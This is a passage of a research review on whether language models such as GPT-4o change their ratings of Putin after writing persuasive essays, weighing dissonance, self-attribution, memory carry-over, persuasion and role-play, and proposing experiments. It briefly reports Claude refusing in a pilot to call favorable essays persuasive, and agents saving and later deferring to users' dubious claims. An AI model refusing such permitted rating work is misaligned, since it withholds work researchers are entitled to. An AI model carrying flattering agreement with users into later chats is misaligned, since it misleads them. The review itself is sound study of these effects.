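If Chammat and colleagues are right, people resemble language models in this respect, because their preferences also stop showing the change when they can no longer recall the choice. They suggest that the change happens only when a person rates the item again and remembers having chosen it. GPT-4o likewise computed its rating of Putin when asked, with the essay in its context. However, neither of Chammat and colleagues' studies involved essays, and they say that the role of memory in induced compliance still needs testing.

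### Removing part of the conversation

Researchers can learn more by changing only part of the context. The mildest change is to put unrelated text between the essay and the question. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that the influence of earlier turns weakens when the topic changes, and that the turn just before matters most. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin would therefore probably shift less if a few questions about cooking came between the essay and the request for ratings. That wouldn't be forgetting, because the whole essay would still be in the context. It would be best to use the same prewritten filler in every conversation, since filler written by the model might carry over some of the essay's tone. A further condition with the filler before the essay would show whether the essay's distance from the question matters or only the total length of the context.

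A researcher can also delete the essay, or the request for it, from the conversation. Two studies of answer quality made similar edits. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with the placeholder "[Response provided]". Quality fell modestly in four models, including GPT-5.2, whereas deleting the whole history reduced it substantially. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged." Across 2,973 conversations with five models, this raised performance slightly, by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set, the gain was almost the same with a single word (0.069) as with the word repeated to match the length of the original reply (0.068), so shortening the context did not explain it. Neither study measured attitudes, but both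 methods would work for Study 1.

Let $g$ be the gap between the ratings in the favorable and hostile versions of a conversation. Keeping or deleting each part gives four gaps:

| | Essay kept | Essay deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **Request kept** | $g_{RE}$: Study 1 | $g_R$: the request, then a placeholder as long as the essay |
| **Request deleted** | $g_E$: the essay after a neutral message | $g_0$: a fresh context |

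The last gap, $g_0$, has an expected value of zero, because without the request and the essay the favorable and hostile versions are identical. The other three are worth measuring. In the table below, 1.5 is roughly the gap in leadership ratings from Study 1, and the other numbers are invented.

| Both kept | Request only | Essay only | What the pattern would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | The text of the essay is enough to explain the shift |
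| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | The request is enough, and the model need not write anything |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Each adds its own effect |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | The shift requires both |
| 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | The request weakens the effect of the essay |

The interaction, $g_{RE} - g_R - g_E + g_0$, is zero in the first three rows, +1.5 in the fourth and -1.0 in the fifth. The fourth row fits dissonance theory best, since the theory attributes the change to having agreed to write the essay. The fifth is also plausible, because the request, when visible to the model, explains why the essay is so one-sided. The second and fourth rows already look unlikely for GPT-4o. Cummins and colleagues found that its ratings followed the side the essay took, whoever wrote it, which suggests that the essay has an effect of its own.

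The request-only condition is the hardest to set up. A placeholder shows that the model replied, so the model may infer that it wrote the essay. The researcher could instead cancel the request before the model answers, for example by saying that they now have enough essays. The researcher would also have to remove the instruction not to base answers on the prior task from all four conditions, because a fresh context contains no prior task.

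### Summaries

Another option, which engineers call compaction, is to replace the conversation with a summary. Coding agents, which are models that use tools to work through long programming tasks, do this automatically when their context fills up.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether compaction resets changes in how a model talks. For example, after a long coding session, a model that would normally say it has no preferences might name Python as its favorite programming language. They copied each session at various points, asked their questions in the copy and then discarded it, so the questions didn't affect the original session. They scored how far the answers departed from the usual assistant style, compared with answers given after meaningless text of the same length.

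Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's average departure changed by only -0.03 on a three-point range. This is weak evidence that the new style survives a summary, because the average departure was just 0.165 to begin with, and the researchers had decided in advance to treat any change smaller than 0.08, about half of that, as negligible. The size and direction of the effect also depended on which model scored the answers. Text from unrelated coding sessions shifted the style by a similar amount, so a summary might preserve the style just by showing that the model is in the middle of programming work.

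If an effect disappears after a summary, the summary may have left out whatever caused it. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test with 20 project requirements, such as a limit of seven retries, scattered through an 88-turn conversation. One round of summarizing preserved 91 percent of them, two rounds 62 percent and three rounds 46 percent. A summary of a conversation from Study 1 might mention only that the user wanted an essay about Putin. Researchers would need to check how favorable each summary was to him before drawing conclusions from the ratings.

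### Notes that carry over into new chats

Memory features also work by adding text to the context. As *PersistBench* (2026) describes, the software typically pastes its saved notes in front of the new question. If the first conversation was $c$ and the notes from it are $m(c)$, the rating in the next chat comes from $p_\theta(y \mid s, m(c), x)$. The essay can now affect the rating, but only through the notes.

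In February 2026, *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* reported an experiment in which attitudes seemed to carry over in this way. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarized documents for a simulated manager, who either accepted the work quickly or rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining why. After repeated rejection, agents were more critical of the system they lived under, by about 2 to 5 percent of the seven-point scale. In a preliminary follow-up of 320 sessions, agents also wrote a note to a future instance of themselves. New agents received the notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, those with notes from agents whose work had been repeatedly rejected still gave more critical answers.

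It is harder to say that the new agents inherited an attitude. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. An agent that reads about arbitrary rules and having no say may become more critical for the same reason it would after reading a stranger's complaint. Giving some agents the same note attributed to a different author would help separate these explanations.

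*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested carry-over on a much larger scale, with sixteen models and two agent frameworks. In the first chat, a user made a dubious claim, for example that throwing things away is never the right response to clutter. The second chat included none of the first, so the claim could carry over only through notes the agent had chosen to write. When the agent had saved the claim, its later answers relied on it in 68.1 percent of runs, compared with 35.6 percent when it had saved nothing. The second figure is how often models side with such a claim without having seen it before.

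The agents decided for themselves what to save, so part of the difference of 32.5 points could reflect which claims they saved and which agents saved most. Among runs of the same task, the difference was 28.4 points. An experimental change gives better evidence. When the researchers firmly told one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save such claims, its save rate in one framework fell from 22.8 to 14.2 percent, and its reliance on the claims fell from 35.3 to 29.3 percent. If each claim it no longer saved reduced reliance by 28.4 points, we would expect a drop of only

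$$(0.228 - 0.142) \times 28.4 \approx 2.4 \text{ points},$$

while the actual drop was 6.0. The remaining notes were also less likely to present the claim as an established fact or preference, which may account for some of the rest.

Newer models relied on the claims less often. In the same framework, GPT-6 Sol did so in 15.2 percent of runs, compared with 70.8 percent for GPT-5.5. But the latest generation of models still relied on 40.8 percent of saved claims, compared with 16.8 percent of unsaved ones. Because the claims came from users, these results are about lasting agreement with a user and don't show whether a model's own essay would have the same effect.

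Notes can also change answers for reasons unrelated to the attitude under study. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user made a passing remark, for example about being anxious or disliking numbers, and five models wrote notes about the chat. Between 78 and 100 percent of the notes turned the remark into a lasting trait. The researchers then measured how often the models left important information out of a later answer. Gemini's rate was 14 percentage points higher with these notes than without any earlier chat, but notes from the same chat without the remark also raised it by 11 points, from 16 to 27 percent. Only DeepSeek showed a clear effect of the remark itself, of 8 points. So if a model rates Putin differently with notes from a favorable essay than with no notes, the difference may come from having notes at all rather than from the essay. The control should be notes from a conversation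 about something else, such as the bell curve.

Even with a good control, the notes may give the model more information about the user than about itself. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports that a note identifying the user as a Republican made six models cite more right-leaning sources, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about every fifth answer. A note identifying the user as a Democrat had a smaller effect in the other direction, which was statistically clear only when compared with a placebo note. The models could have been adapting to the user without changing their own views. Similarly, a note that a user once requested a flattering essay about Putin might raise the next rating because it suggests that the user admires him.

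To test carry-over from Study 1, researchers could collect the notes a model saves after favorable, hostile and bell curve essays, and assign them at random to new conversations on accounts that never held the original conversations. Random assignment would prevent agents' choices about what to save from confounding the results. Researchers could edit some notes to keep only the information about Putin, and others to keep only the information about the user. If only the notes about the user raised the ratings, the model would be adapting to the user, and carry-over of its attitude toward Putin would not be needed to explain the result.

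## Whether it matters that the model wrote the essay itself

In dissonance theory, it matters who wrote an essay and whether they had to. A student who agreed to argue for a tuition increase has acted against her own opinion, while a student who reads the same essay in the campus newspaper may be persuaded by it without having done so. In Study 2, Lehr and colleagues varied how much choice GPT-4o appeared to have about its essay. Cummins and colleagues varied who supplied the essay. Neither team varied both in these studies, so each result could also fit the other team's explanation.

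### Ordering the essay or offering a choice

Study 2 had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half used the apparent-choice request from Study 1, and in the other half the researchers ordered the model to write the essay. For a favorable essay, they wrote "you must write a pro-Putin essay" and ended with "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." They also requested the control essays on the normal distribution in both ways. Everything after the essay was the same as in Study 1.

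The table gives the average combined score, standardized over all 900 conversations. The standard deviation within each condition was between 0.4 and 0.7. Each d compares an essay about Putin with the control essay requested in the same way.

| Essay | Average with apparent choice | Average when ordered | d with apparent choice | d when ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 1.241 | 0.846 | 2.748 | 2.006 |
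| Control | 0.005 | -0.100 | | |
| Hostile | -1.081 | -0.913 | 1.827 | 1.368 |

The gap between favorable and hostile essays was 1.759 when the researchers gave an order and 2.322 when they offered a choice. The effect of choice is the difference between the two gaps:

$$(1.241 + 1.081) - (0.846 + 0.913) = 0.563$$

Apparent choice therefore widened the gap by about a third, and chance can't plausibly explain an effect of that size in a sample this large. But a gap three-quarters as large appeared even when GPT-4o was ordered to write the essay, whereas classic dissonance theory predicts little change in people who had no choice. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest that the essay's presence in the context may explain the shift under orders.

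The effect looks much weaker for hostile essays. Choice raised the score by 0.395 after favorable essays but lowered it by only 0.168 after hostile ones. Lehr and colleagues call this imbalance illusory, because the choice wording also raised the control score, by 0.105. If the wording raises every score by that amount, the effect of choice is

$$0.395 - 0.105 = 0.290 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -0.168 - 0.105 = -0.273,$$

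which is nearly the same on both sides. The correction is reasonable, and the effect for hostile essays remains statistically clear after it ($p = 0.005$). It does raise the question of why being free to choose a type of essay about the bell curve would improve GPT-4o's opinion of Putin. The difference of 0.105 has a standard error of about 0.06, so it may be chance. If it is real, the choice wording can change ratings of Putin where there is no conflict between essay and attitude to resolve.

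The first six pilot studies also compared ordering the model to write an essay with giving it a choice. The table shows the difference between ratings after favorable and hostile essays, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Pilot | Conversations per condition | Gap when ordered | Gap with apparent choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, overall leadership | 50 | 2.360 | 3.040 | 0.680 |
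| Putin, vision | 50 | 0.560 | 1.080 | 0.520 |
| Putin, leadership style | 50 | 3.140 | 3.260 | 0.120 |
| Xi, overall leadership | 20 | 2.175 | 2.350 | 0.175 |
| Xi, with a question about choice | 20 | 1.025 | 1.950 | 0.925 |
| El-Sisi, with a question about choice | 15 | 2.000 | 2.667 | 0.667 |

Choice widened the gap every time, though in the third and fourth pilots the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Worried by those two results, the researchers strengthened the manipulation. After the essay, they asked GPT-4o whether it agreed that it had "just freely chose to write a highly positive essay" about Xi, or an equivalent question for the other conditions. The larger differences that followed are hard to interpret, because the question also described the essay again shortly before the rating.

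The pilots differ on which essays choice affected. In the first, choice lowered the leadership rating after hostile essays from 2.88 to 2.10 but made no clear difference after favorable ones. In the El-Sisi pilot, choice affected the rating after favorable essays but made no clear difference after hostile ones. The requests, and possibly the model, changed between pilots, which may fully explain the difference. Still, the effect of choice in GPT-4o seems real but less consistent than the Study 2 averages suggest.

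### Whether choice produced better essays

GPT-4o might have written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, and then been more influenced by them. To check this, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on the writer's apparent opinion of him, how positively the essay portrayed him, its clarity, and how satisfying it would be to a reader who agreed with it. They used the last question instead of asking about persuasiveness because, in a pilot, Claude had consistently refused to call favorable essays persuasive and had given lower scores to more favorable ones.

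GPT-4o's essays differed only slightly depending on whether it had a choice. With a choice, its favorable essays portrayed Putin a little more positively (6.41 against 6.28 on a seven-point scale). Its hostile essays were a little milder (1.14 against 1.04), yet they lowered the ratings more. Adjusting for all four of Claude's scores reduced the effect of choice only from 0.563 to 0.528.

This makes better essays an unlikely explanation, but the check has limits. Claude's average clarity ratings were between 6.87 and 6.97 out of 7 in every condition, which left almost no room for a difference to show. Four scores also can't capture everything about a 600-word essay. An essay that GPT-4o wrote under orders might, for instance, contain more signs that it was an assignment. A more convincing test would swap the essays, placing those written under orders after the choice request and those written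 by choice after the order. If the effect of choice still appeared with the choice request, differences between the essays could not be causing it.

### From a choice effect to a self

Lehr and colleagues conclude from this effect that GPT-4o has developed "some functional analog to the human sense of self." They argue that if praise in the context simply makes more praise likely, it should do so whether or not the model chose to write it. Since choice did matter, they infer that something else must be involved. They say that every major explanation of why choice matters in people refers to a self, including dissonance theory and the rival theory that people work out what they think by observing what they have freely done.

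They say the results don't suggest that GPT-4o is conscious, has free will or experiences dissonance as people do. They think "emergent mimicry" is the most likely explanation, but say they can't know how closely the model's mechanisms match ours. A modest reading of their claim is that GPT-4o's later answers depend on whether the context presents an earlier action as its own free choice, which is a reasonable, testable hypothesis.

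Study 2 doesn't yet establish even this modest claim. The context contains the request as well as the essay, so any difference between the two requests could affect the rating. Lehr and colleagues say that they kept everything except choice constant, but the requests differ in other ways:

| | Apparent choice | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Polite throughout | Ends by insisting |
| Reason for wanting this side | The researchers have enough of the other | None |
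| Sides named in the final instruction | Both | One |
| Mentions other essays | Yes | No |

The difference in attitude shift probably doesn't come from favorable words in the request simply adding to those in the essay. If it did, the order for a favorable essay should have produced the larger shift, because it uses the words "pro-Putin," "positive" and "good leader," while the choice request keeps mentioning both sides. But the order's "I insist" could still weaken the essay's influence by giving the model a reason not to treat the essay as evidence of what its writer thinks.

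Cummins and colleagues object more generally that small, seemingly arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's output, and that Lehr and colleagues have not shown the choice effect to be any different. A purely arbitrary effect would be unlikely to go in the predicted direction in Study 2 and all six of these pilots. However, those studies used similar pairs of requests, so they mainly show that this kind of wording has a repeatable effect on GPT-4o, not which part of the wording matters.

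A better test would vary freedom of choice separately from tone. Researchers could compare an insistent request that leaves the choice open, such as "I insist that you decide for yourself which essay to write," with a polite assignment, such as "Please write the favorable one, since we have enough of the other." If the insistent request had the same effect as the original choice request, and the polite assignment had the same effect as the original order, freedom would explain the results better than tone.

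### Whether people show the choice effect

The comparison with people has also become less secure. Lehr and colleagues describe greater attitude change under free choice as characteristic of humans. But in the largest experiment on the question, the tuition experiment mentioned earlier, writing the essay shifted attitudes and being free to decline it made no clear difference. The experiment had 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, which were in 19 countries according to the Association for Psychological Science. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, who ran it with others, discuss it in *When Replication Fails* (2024).

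The earlier evidence came from much smaller samples. The replication was modeled on a 1983 experiment about banning alcohol from campus, which had 10 people per condition, compared with an average of 1,274 in the replication's final analysis. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred earlier experiments of this kind, none preregistered and most with fewer than 30 people per condition. Small studies give imprecise estimates, and if journals prefer positive results, the published estimates will also tend to be too large.

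Critics replied that the low-choice students had not lacked a choice, since on average they rated their freedom at the midpoint of the scale, possibly because modern consent forms emphasize that participation is voluntary. A reanalysis also found that among students who wrote in favor of the tuition increase, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues answer that nine earlier experiments reported even more perceived freedom in their low-choice groups, and their authors still took the results as support for dissonance theory. They add that the reanalysis shows only a correlation, which may arise because students who strongly oppose higher tuition both feel less free when arguing for it and are harder to persuade.

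A weak manipulation of choice can hide a real effect. But if the replication is right, GPT-4o resembles people in a different way than Lehr and colleagues claim. Both change their attitudes after writing an essay, even when told to write it. The additional effect of choice, which is supposed to reveal something like a self, appears clearly in GPT-4o but not in nearly 5,000 people. GPT-4o may have learned this effect from the psychology literature, in which free choice reliably increases attitude change.

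The replication can't show whether it matters that students wrote the essays themselves, because no group read an essay by someone else. Students who spent several minutes reading good arguments for higher tuition might have shifted just as much.

### Essays supplied by the user

Cummins and colleagues tested the equivalent question on GPT-4o by repeating Study 1 three times, using the original wording, with favorable and hostile essays. In each repetition, the model wrote the essay in some conversations and received it in the user's message in others.

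| Repetition | How the model received the text |
|---|---|
| 1 | The ordinary chat interface |
| 2 | The API |
| 3 | A single block of text, with labels saying whether the model or the user wrote the essay |

GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay every time, including when the user had provided all of the text. So an essay can change GPT-4o's ratings even if the model didn't write it. Cummins and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to its context in general and that there was no dissonance between its essay and its attitude.

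The result is strong evidence against reading Study 1 as dissonance, but it doesn't show that authorship makes no difference. The letter shows the average ratings in a bar chart. Its text states that the shift occurred in every condition, but doesn't give the shift's size or report a test of whether that size depended on who wrote the essay. In an invented example, if the gap between favorable and hostile essays were 1.0 points for supplied essays and 1.5 for GPT-4o's own, both gaps could be statistically clear, but a third of the shift after its own essays would still depend on authorship.

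Cummins and colleagues also didn't vary choice, although the case for a self rests on the effect of choice in Study 2. An experiment in which every request offers the same apparent choice can't undermine that evidence. To undermine it, an experiment would have to show that the effect disappears with different wording, or that it also appears when someone else wrote the essay.

The critics' second, conceptual argument is that the context is a fact about how language models work rather than a rival hypothesis, since anything that affects a model's answer has to do so through the context. This is right for a model with fixed weights, and it exposes a weakness in how Lehr and colleagues set up the debate. But it doesn't favor the critics either, because a model with something like a self would also be sensitive to certain things in its context, such as which actions the context presents as its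 own. We still need to know which features of the context change the rating.

In their published response, Lehr and colleagues reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as human. They repeat that the model mimics dissonance and that their results do not indicate sentience. They also announce new data that "invalidate" the critics' claim about the evidence. To support the view that authorship matters, such data would have to show that GPT-4o's own essays change its ratings more than supplied essays with the same content.

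### Whether a model treats its own words differently

Cummins and colleagues go too far when they also argue that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish text it generated from text the user provided, because both become part of the same context. Chat software marks where each turn begins and whose it is, and these markers are part of the model's input. During training, the model also learns to treat the two kinds of turn differently, for example by following the user's instructions and continuing the assistant's side of the conversation.

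The latitude experiments by Kumaran and colleagues show that a model can be less likely to change its earlier answer when that answer is visible. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1 percent of cases when its first answer was visible, compared with 32.5 percent when it was hidden. The difference was largest when the advice contradicted the first answer. In those cases, showing the first answer cut the rate of change from 85.0 to 39.2 percent. When the first answer was visible and the model received no advice, it never changed its answer.

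To test whether the model was simply copying what it saw, the researchers gave it an easy task, deciding which of two numbers was even. In one condition, they replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model then abandoned the displayed answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when the displayed answer was its own, so its response still depended on the question. But in about a quarter of cases it kept a wrong answer it had never given, even though it could do the task perfectly.

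When Kumaran and colleagues attributed a model's first answer to another model, the effect of seeing it disappeared. This refutes the general claim that models treat all text in the context alike, whatever its source, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o gave extra weight to its own essay about Putin. Sticking to an answer is different from moving a rating toward an essay, and GPT-4o had not rated Putin before it wrote. The experiments also used factual questions, on which a model's first answer is some evidence about what is true.

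In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judge the same output more favorably when it appears in their own earlier turn, but that explicitly telling them they wrote it has little effect. A study of essays should therefore vary whose turn the essay appears in separately from what the model is told about who wrote it.

### Whether a model can recognize its own writing

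A model might also recognize its own text by style, without markers or labels. Earlier research disagreed about how well models can do this. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that the disagreement comes largely from differences in how researchers asked. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and computer code. A model had to either pick its own text from a pair or say whether it had written a single text. The texts appeared either in the user's message or as the model's own earlier replies.

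Models were better at recognizing their own writing when shown two texts rather than one, and when the texts were in the user's message. Much of their success came from claiming whichever text was better. Strong models did well when the other text came from a weak model, but models did worse than chance when it came from a much stronger model. When asked to pick between two texts, models that often preferred their own text also tended to recognize it. But most models still scored above chance against models of similar strength, so quality doesn't fully explain their success.

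Study 1 most resembles the case where a single text appears in the model's own earlier turn. In that case, when the texts were of roughly equal quality, all 12 models the researchers could compare scored within five percentage points of chance. The scoring gives equal weight to a model's own texts and those of others, so a model that claimed every text as its own would score exactly 50 percent. The result is therefore compatible with models treating any text in their turn as their own. If GPT-4o did the same, a researcher could put another writer's essay in its turn and expect much the same rating as after its own essay.

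A familiar style could affect a rating even if the model can't report who wrote the text, so this would still need testing. St. Amand and colleagues also found that recognition can influence judgment. After they trained one small model, GPT-OSS 20B, to recognize its own writing, it ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 ranks higher among those of several models. When they instead trained it to claim another model's writing as its own, it moved that model's answers up by 1.14 ranks. The effect was weaker in a second model and reversed in most conditions in a third. The models were judging writing quality, so these results don't show whether recognizing its own essay about Putin would change a model's rating of Putin.

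### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Who actually produced the essay can't by itself affect the model's ratings. If a researcher copies GPT-4o's essay into the model's turn of a new conversation and keeps everything else the same, the model receives the same context and gives each rating the same probability. The ratings can depend on how the essay is written, where it appears, whom the prompt identifies as its author, and whether the request offered a choice. An experiment could vary these four factors independently.

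| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Author | The tested model or another model |
| Turn | The assistant's or the user's |
| Stated attribution | "You wrote this essay," "Another AI model wrote this essay," or nothing |
| Choice | Apparent choice or an order |

With a favorable and a hostile essay for each combination, there are $2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 48$ conditions. The researchers would collect all the essays in advance and match the two models' essays for length, clarity and how strongly they take a side. Every conversation would show the original request, so that the tested model could see whether the writer had a choice. The essay would appear in one turn or the other, followed by the sentence about who wrote it. Some combinations would contain a false statement, such as crediting the tested model's essay to another model. These conditions separate the author's style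 from the stated attribution.

For each combination, the researchers would calculate the gap between ratings after favorable and hostile essays. The explanations make different predictions about it.

| Result | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|
| The gap is the same in all conditions | Only the content of the essay matters |
| It is wider for essays in the assistant's turn | The model gives more weight to text marked as its own |
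| It is wider for the tested model's essays, wherever they appear | Style or recognition matters |
| It is wider when the prompt credits the essay to the tested model | The stated attribution matters |
| Choice widens it equally for both stated authors | The wording matters, or the model treats voluntary essays as more informative |
| Choice widens it only for essays credited to the tested model | The model responds to what the context presents as its own choice |

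The last two rows are the most important for the dispute. Let $C$ be the amount by which choice widens the gap. The modest version of the claim by Lehr and colleagues predicts that

$$C_{\text{credited to the tested model}} - C_{\text{credited to another model}} > 0.$$

Study 2 measured only something like the first term, because GPT-4o wrote every essay in its own turn. If the second term were just as large, the choice effect would be the same for a stranger's essay, so it would not be evidence of a self.

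Detecting this difference takes more data than detecting the choice effect itself. In Study 2, with 150 conversations per condition, the effect of 0.563 had a standard error of 0.090. The difference between two such effects would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.090^2 + 0.090^2} \approx 0.127.$$

That is precise enough if choice has no effect for essays credited to another model. If the effect were half as large for those essays, the researchers would need about 240 conversations per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They could reach that number by combining the results for both authors and both turns, with 60 conversations in each of the 48 conditions. The total would be 2,880 conversations, about three times as many as in Study 2.

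The researchers should write several versions of the choice request and the order, including an insistent choice request and a polite order. If they used only one pair of requests and found that choice matters only for essays credited to the tested model, they still wouldn't know whether the model was responding to having a choice or to the words "I insist."

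## Whether the shift is persuasion, imitation or role-play

GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved toward an essay's view of him even when the user had supplied the essay, so the text itself must affect the rating. It could do so in at least three ways.

In persuasion, the model treats the essay's arguments as evidence. For example, a claim that Russian incomes rose sharply under Putin leads the model to rate him higher. In imitation, the model continues the tone of the earlier text regardless of the reasons given, so praise leads to more praise. In role-play, the model infers from the text what kind of person is speaking and answers as that person would. An essay full of praise suggests an admirer, who would give a high rating. Shanahan and colleagues describe everything a chatbot writes as role-play, but we can still ask the narrower question of whether role-play explains a particular shift.

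Of persuasion, imitation and role-play, only persuasion resembles what people usually mean by changing one's mind. The three can operate together, or alongside a tendency to agree with whoever is asking.

### What each process predicts

Persuasion, imitation and role-play all raise the rating after a favorable essay and lower it after a hostile one, so Study 1 can't distinguish them. The expected results differ when researchers change something other than the essay's stance.

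| Change | Persuasion | Imitation | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace good arguments with bad ones in the same tone | Smaller shift | Same shift | Similar shift |
| Ask about something else | Ratings change only where the arguments apply | Any rating that comes next may rise | Ratings change wherever an admirer of Putin would have different views |
| Have the model act instead of giving a rating | Actions change along with the rating | Little effect on actions | Actions change if the character would act that way |
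| Add a rebuttal | Effect depends on how good it is | Effect depends on its tone, length and position | Effect depends on who makes it |
| Present the essay as a speech in a novel | Arguments keep most of their force | Same shift | Much smaller shift |

Suppose the essay praises Putin's economic policies and the model then rates a film. Persuasion by the essay should not raise the rating, but imitation of its cheerful tone could. If the next question is about NATO, imitation should make the answer slightly more favorable, while role-playing an admirer of Putin should make it less favorable, because such admirers tend to dislike NATO.

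A retraction from the writer, such as "I don't believe any of this; I was paid to write it," would also help distinguish persuasion from role-play. It contains no argument about Putin, so most of the shift should remain if the essay persuaded the model. If the model is role-playing, most of the shift should disappear, because the essay no longer shows what the speaker thinks. Presenting the essay as fiction should work similarly, although a model might reasonably discount factual claims in a novel. The existing evidence on stories and conversations comes mainly from measurements of models' internal activity.

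These predictions are only tendencies. For example, a well-argued essay may also suggest a more sincere admirer, so argument quality could matter a little even in role-play.

### Debates, books and actions

Geng and colleagues tested models on four tasks, asking the same question before and after each. In debates, two models from different companies tried to convince each other over ten rounds. In persuasion tasks, only one model did the persuading, using an assigned technique such as presenting facts or citing respected figures. In reading tasks, a model read up to 80,000 words of a political work and summarized the parts that captured its spirit. In research tasks, it searched the web for material about the same work and wrote a report.

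The debates and persuasion tasks used 30 safety requests and 30 moral dilemmas on which the paired models disagreed, with three runs of each. The reading and research tasks used 51 political questions and 14 works, half conservative and half progressive. The table gives the percentage of two-option answers that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column shows results for the technique of presenting facts.

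| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
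| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

On the scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points against its first answer after debates.

None of the conditions simply asked the question again. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, cites statistical tests as evidence that the shifts aren't noise. But the tests for reading compare the share of changed answers with zero. That share can't be negative, so a model that answered somewhat randomly would pass the test without having read anything. (The summary also describes Grok 4 as "trained on" the political texts. The model only had them in its context.)

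The research column can partly substitute for the missing control. GPT-5 changed only 1.7 percent of its answers after research, so its base rate of change on the political questions is probably no higher than that, unless the research made its answers steadier. The text therefore probably caused most of the changes after reading, when GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent of its answers. The debates used different questions, so they have no such comparison. Selecting questions on which two models disagree probably also selects close calls, which have a high base rate of change.

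Models became more conservative after conservative works and more progressive after progressive ones. Grok 4's 27.2 percent is an average of about 34 percent after conservative works and 20 percent after progressive ones. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models had more room to move right because they started out leaning left.

All three processes predict movement in these directions. The debates are some evidence against imitation, because each model's own replies argued for the side it started on. If a model had mainly continued its own earlier text, it should have kept its answer. But it could still have been copying or giving in to its opponent.

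In the reading task, the changes spread further than one would expect from persuasion on specific issues. After reading Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, first published in 1953, Grok 4 changed 24 of its 51 answers (47.1 percent). The questions included banning TikTok and requiring insurers to cover IVF, and neither TikTok nor IVF existed when Kirk wrote. The book defends general principles that could apply to new issues, so persuasion remains possible. But role-play easily explains the spread, because a reader who knows that a speaker admires Kirk can guess the speaker's views on many subjects. *The Prince* gives fewer clues to its author's views on American politics, and changed only 15.7 percent of Grok 4's answers.

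Geng and colleagues also removed the sentences most relevant to each question from some of the texts. With three conservative works and ten questions, Grok 4 changed 90 percent of its answers after reading the full text, and the same share with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of the text matters more than information about the topic. However, Grok 4 also changed 90 percent of its answers when it read only those 200 sentences. Either part of the text was enough to produce the full shift, so the test shows that topic-specific arguments aren't necessary, but not that they have no effect.

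### When answers and actions disagree

To measure actions, the researchers either described a situation and asked what the model would do, or gave it simulated tools. In one scenario, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny each applicant. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which political position the action implied.

An action can be weak evidence of a position. In the published example, the agent denied entry to an applicant who had no documents, and the judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. An official who wanted looser rules might have done the same while the current rules applied. The judge also had to pick one of two sides, so a small change in the details of a compromise could change which side the judge chose.

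GPT-5's actions changed almost as often after research (9.9 percent) as after reading (10.1 percent), although its answers changed far less after research. The simplest explanation is that many of these action changes were part of the base rate. Grok 4's actions, by contrast, changed in 64.1 percent of scenarios after *The Conservative Mind* but only 10.3 percent after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. (The figures for individual works average about 33 percent, but the main table gives 23.3 percent, so the overall rate is uncertain.) A model that was only continuing the tone of a book would be unlikely to make different decisions at a checkpoint, so persuasion and role-play both explain Grok 4's actions better than imitation does.

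In the persuasion tasks, answers and actions responded differently to persuasion technique. When the persuading model cited respected figures, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its answers least often (15.1 percent) but its actions most often (43.9 percent). Across GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, technique had a statistically significant effect on answers ($p = 0.004$) but not on actions ($p = 0.98$). If better arguments had changed the models' evaluations and those evaluations had guided their actions, technique should have affected both, though the measure of actions may have been too noisy to show an effect. Actions also kept changing with more rounds of persuasion, whereas most of the change in answers came early.

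### Whether better arguments move models more

Researchers can test persuasion directly by keeping the side and the topic fixed and varying only the strength of the evidence. Qi and Lerman (2026) did this with 12 health claims in *Confident but Conflicted*. Some were clearly false, such as the claim that 5G signals break apart human DNA. Others exaggerated a real effect or stated a reasonable view in absolute terms, such as the claim that walking 10,000 steps has "zero" extra benefit over 7,500.

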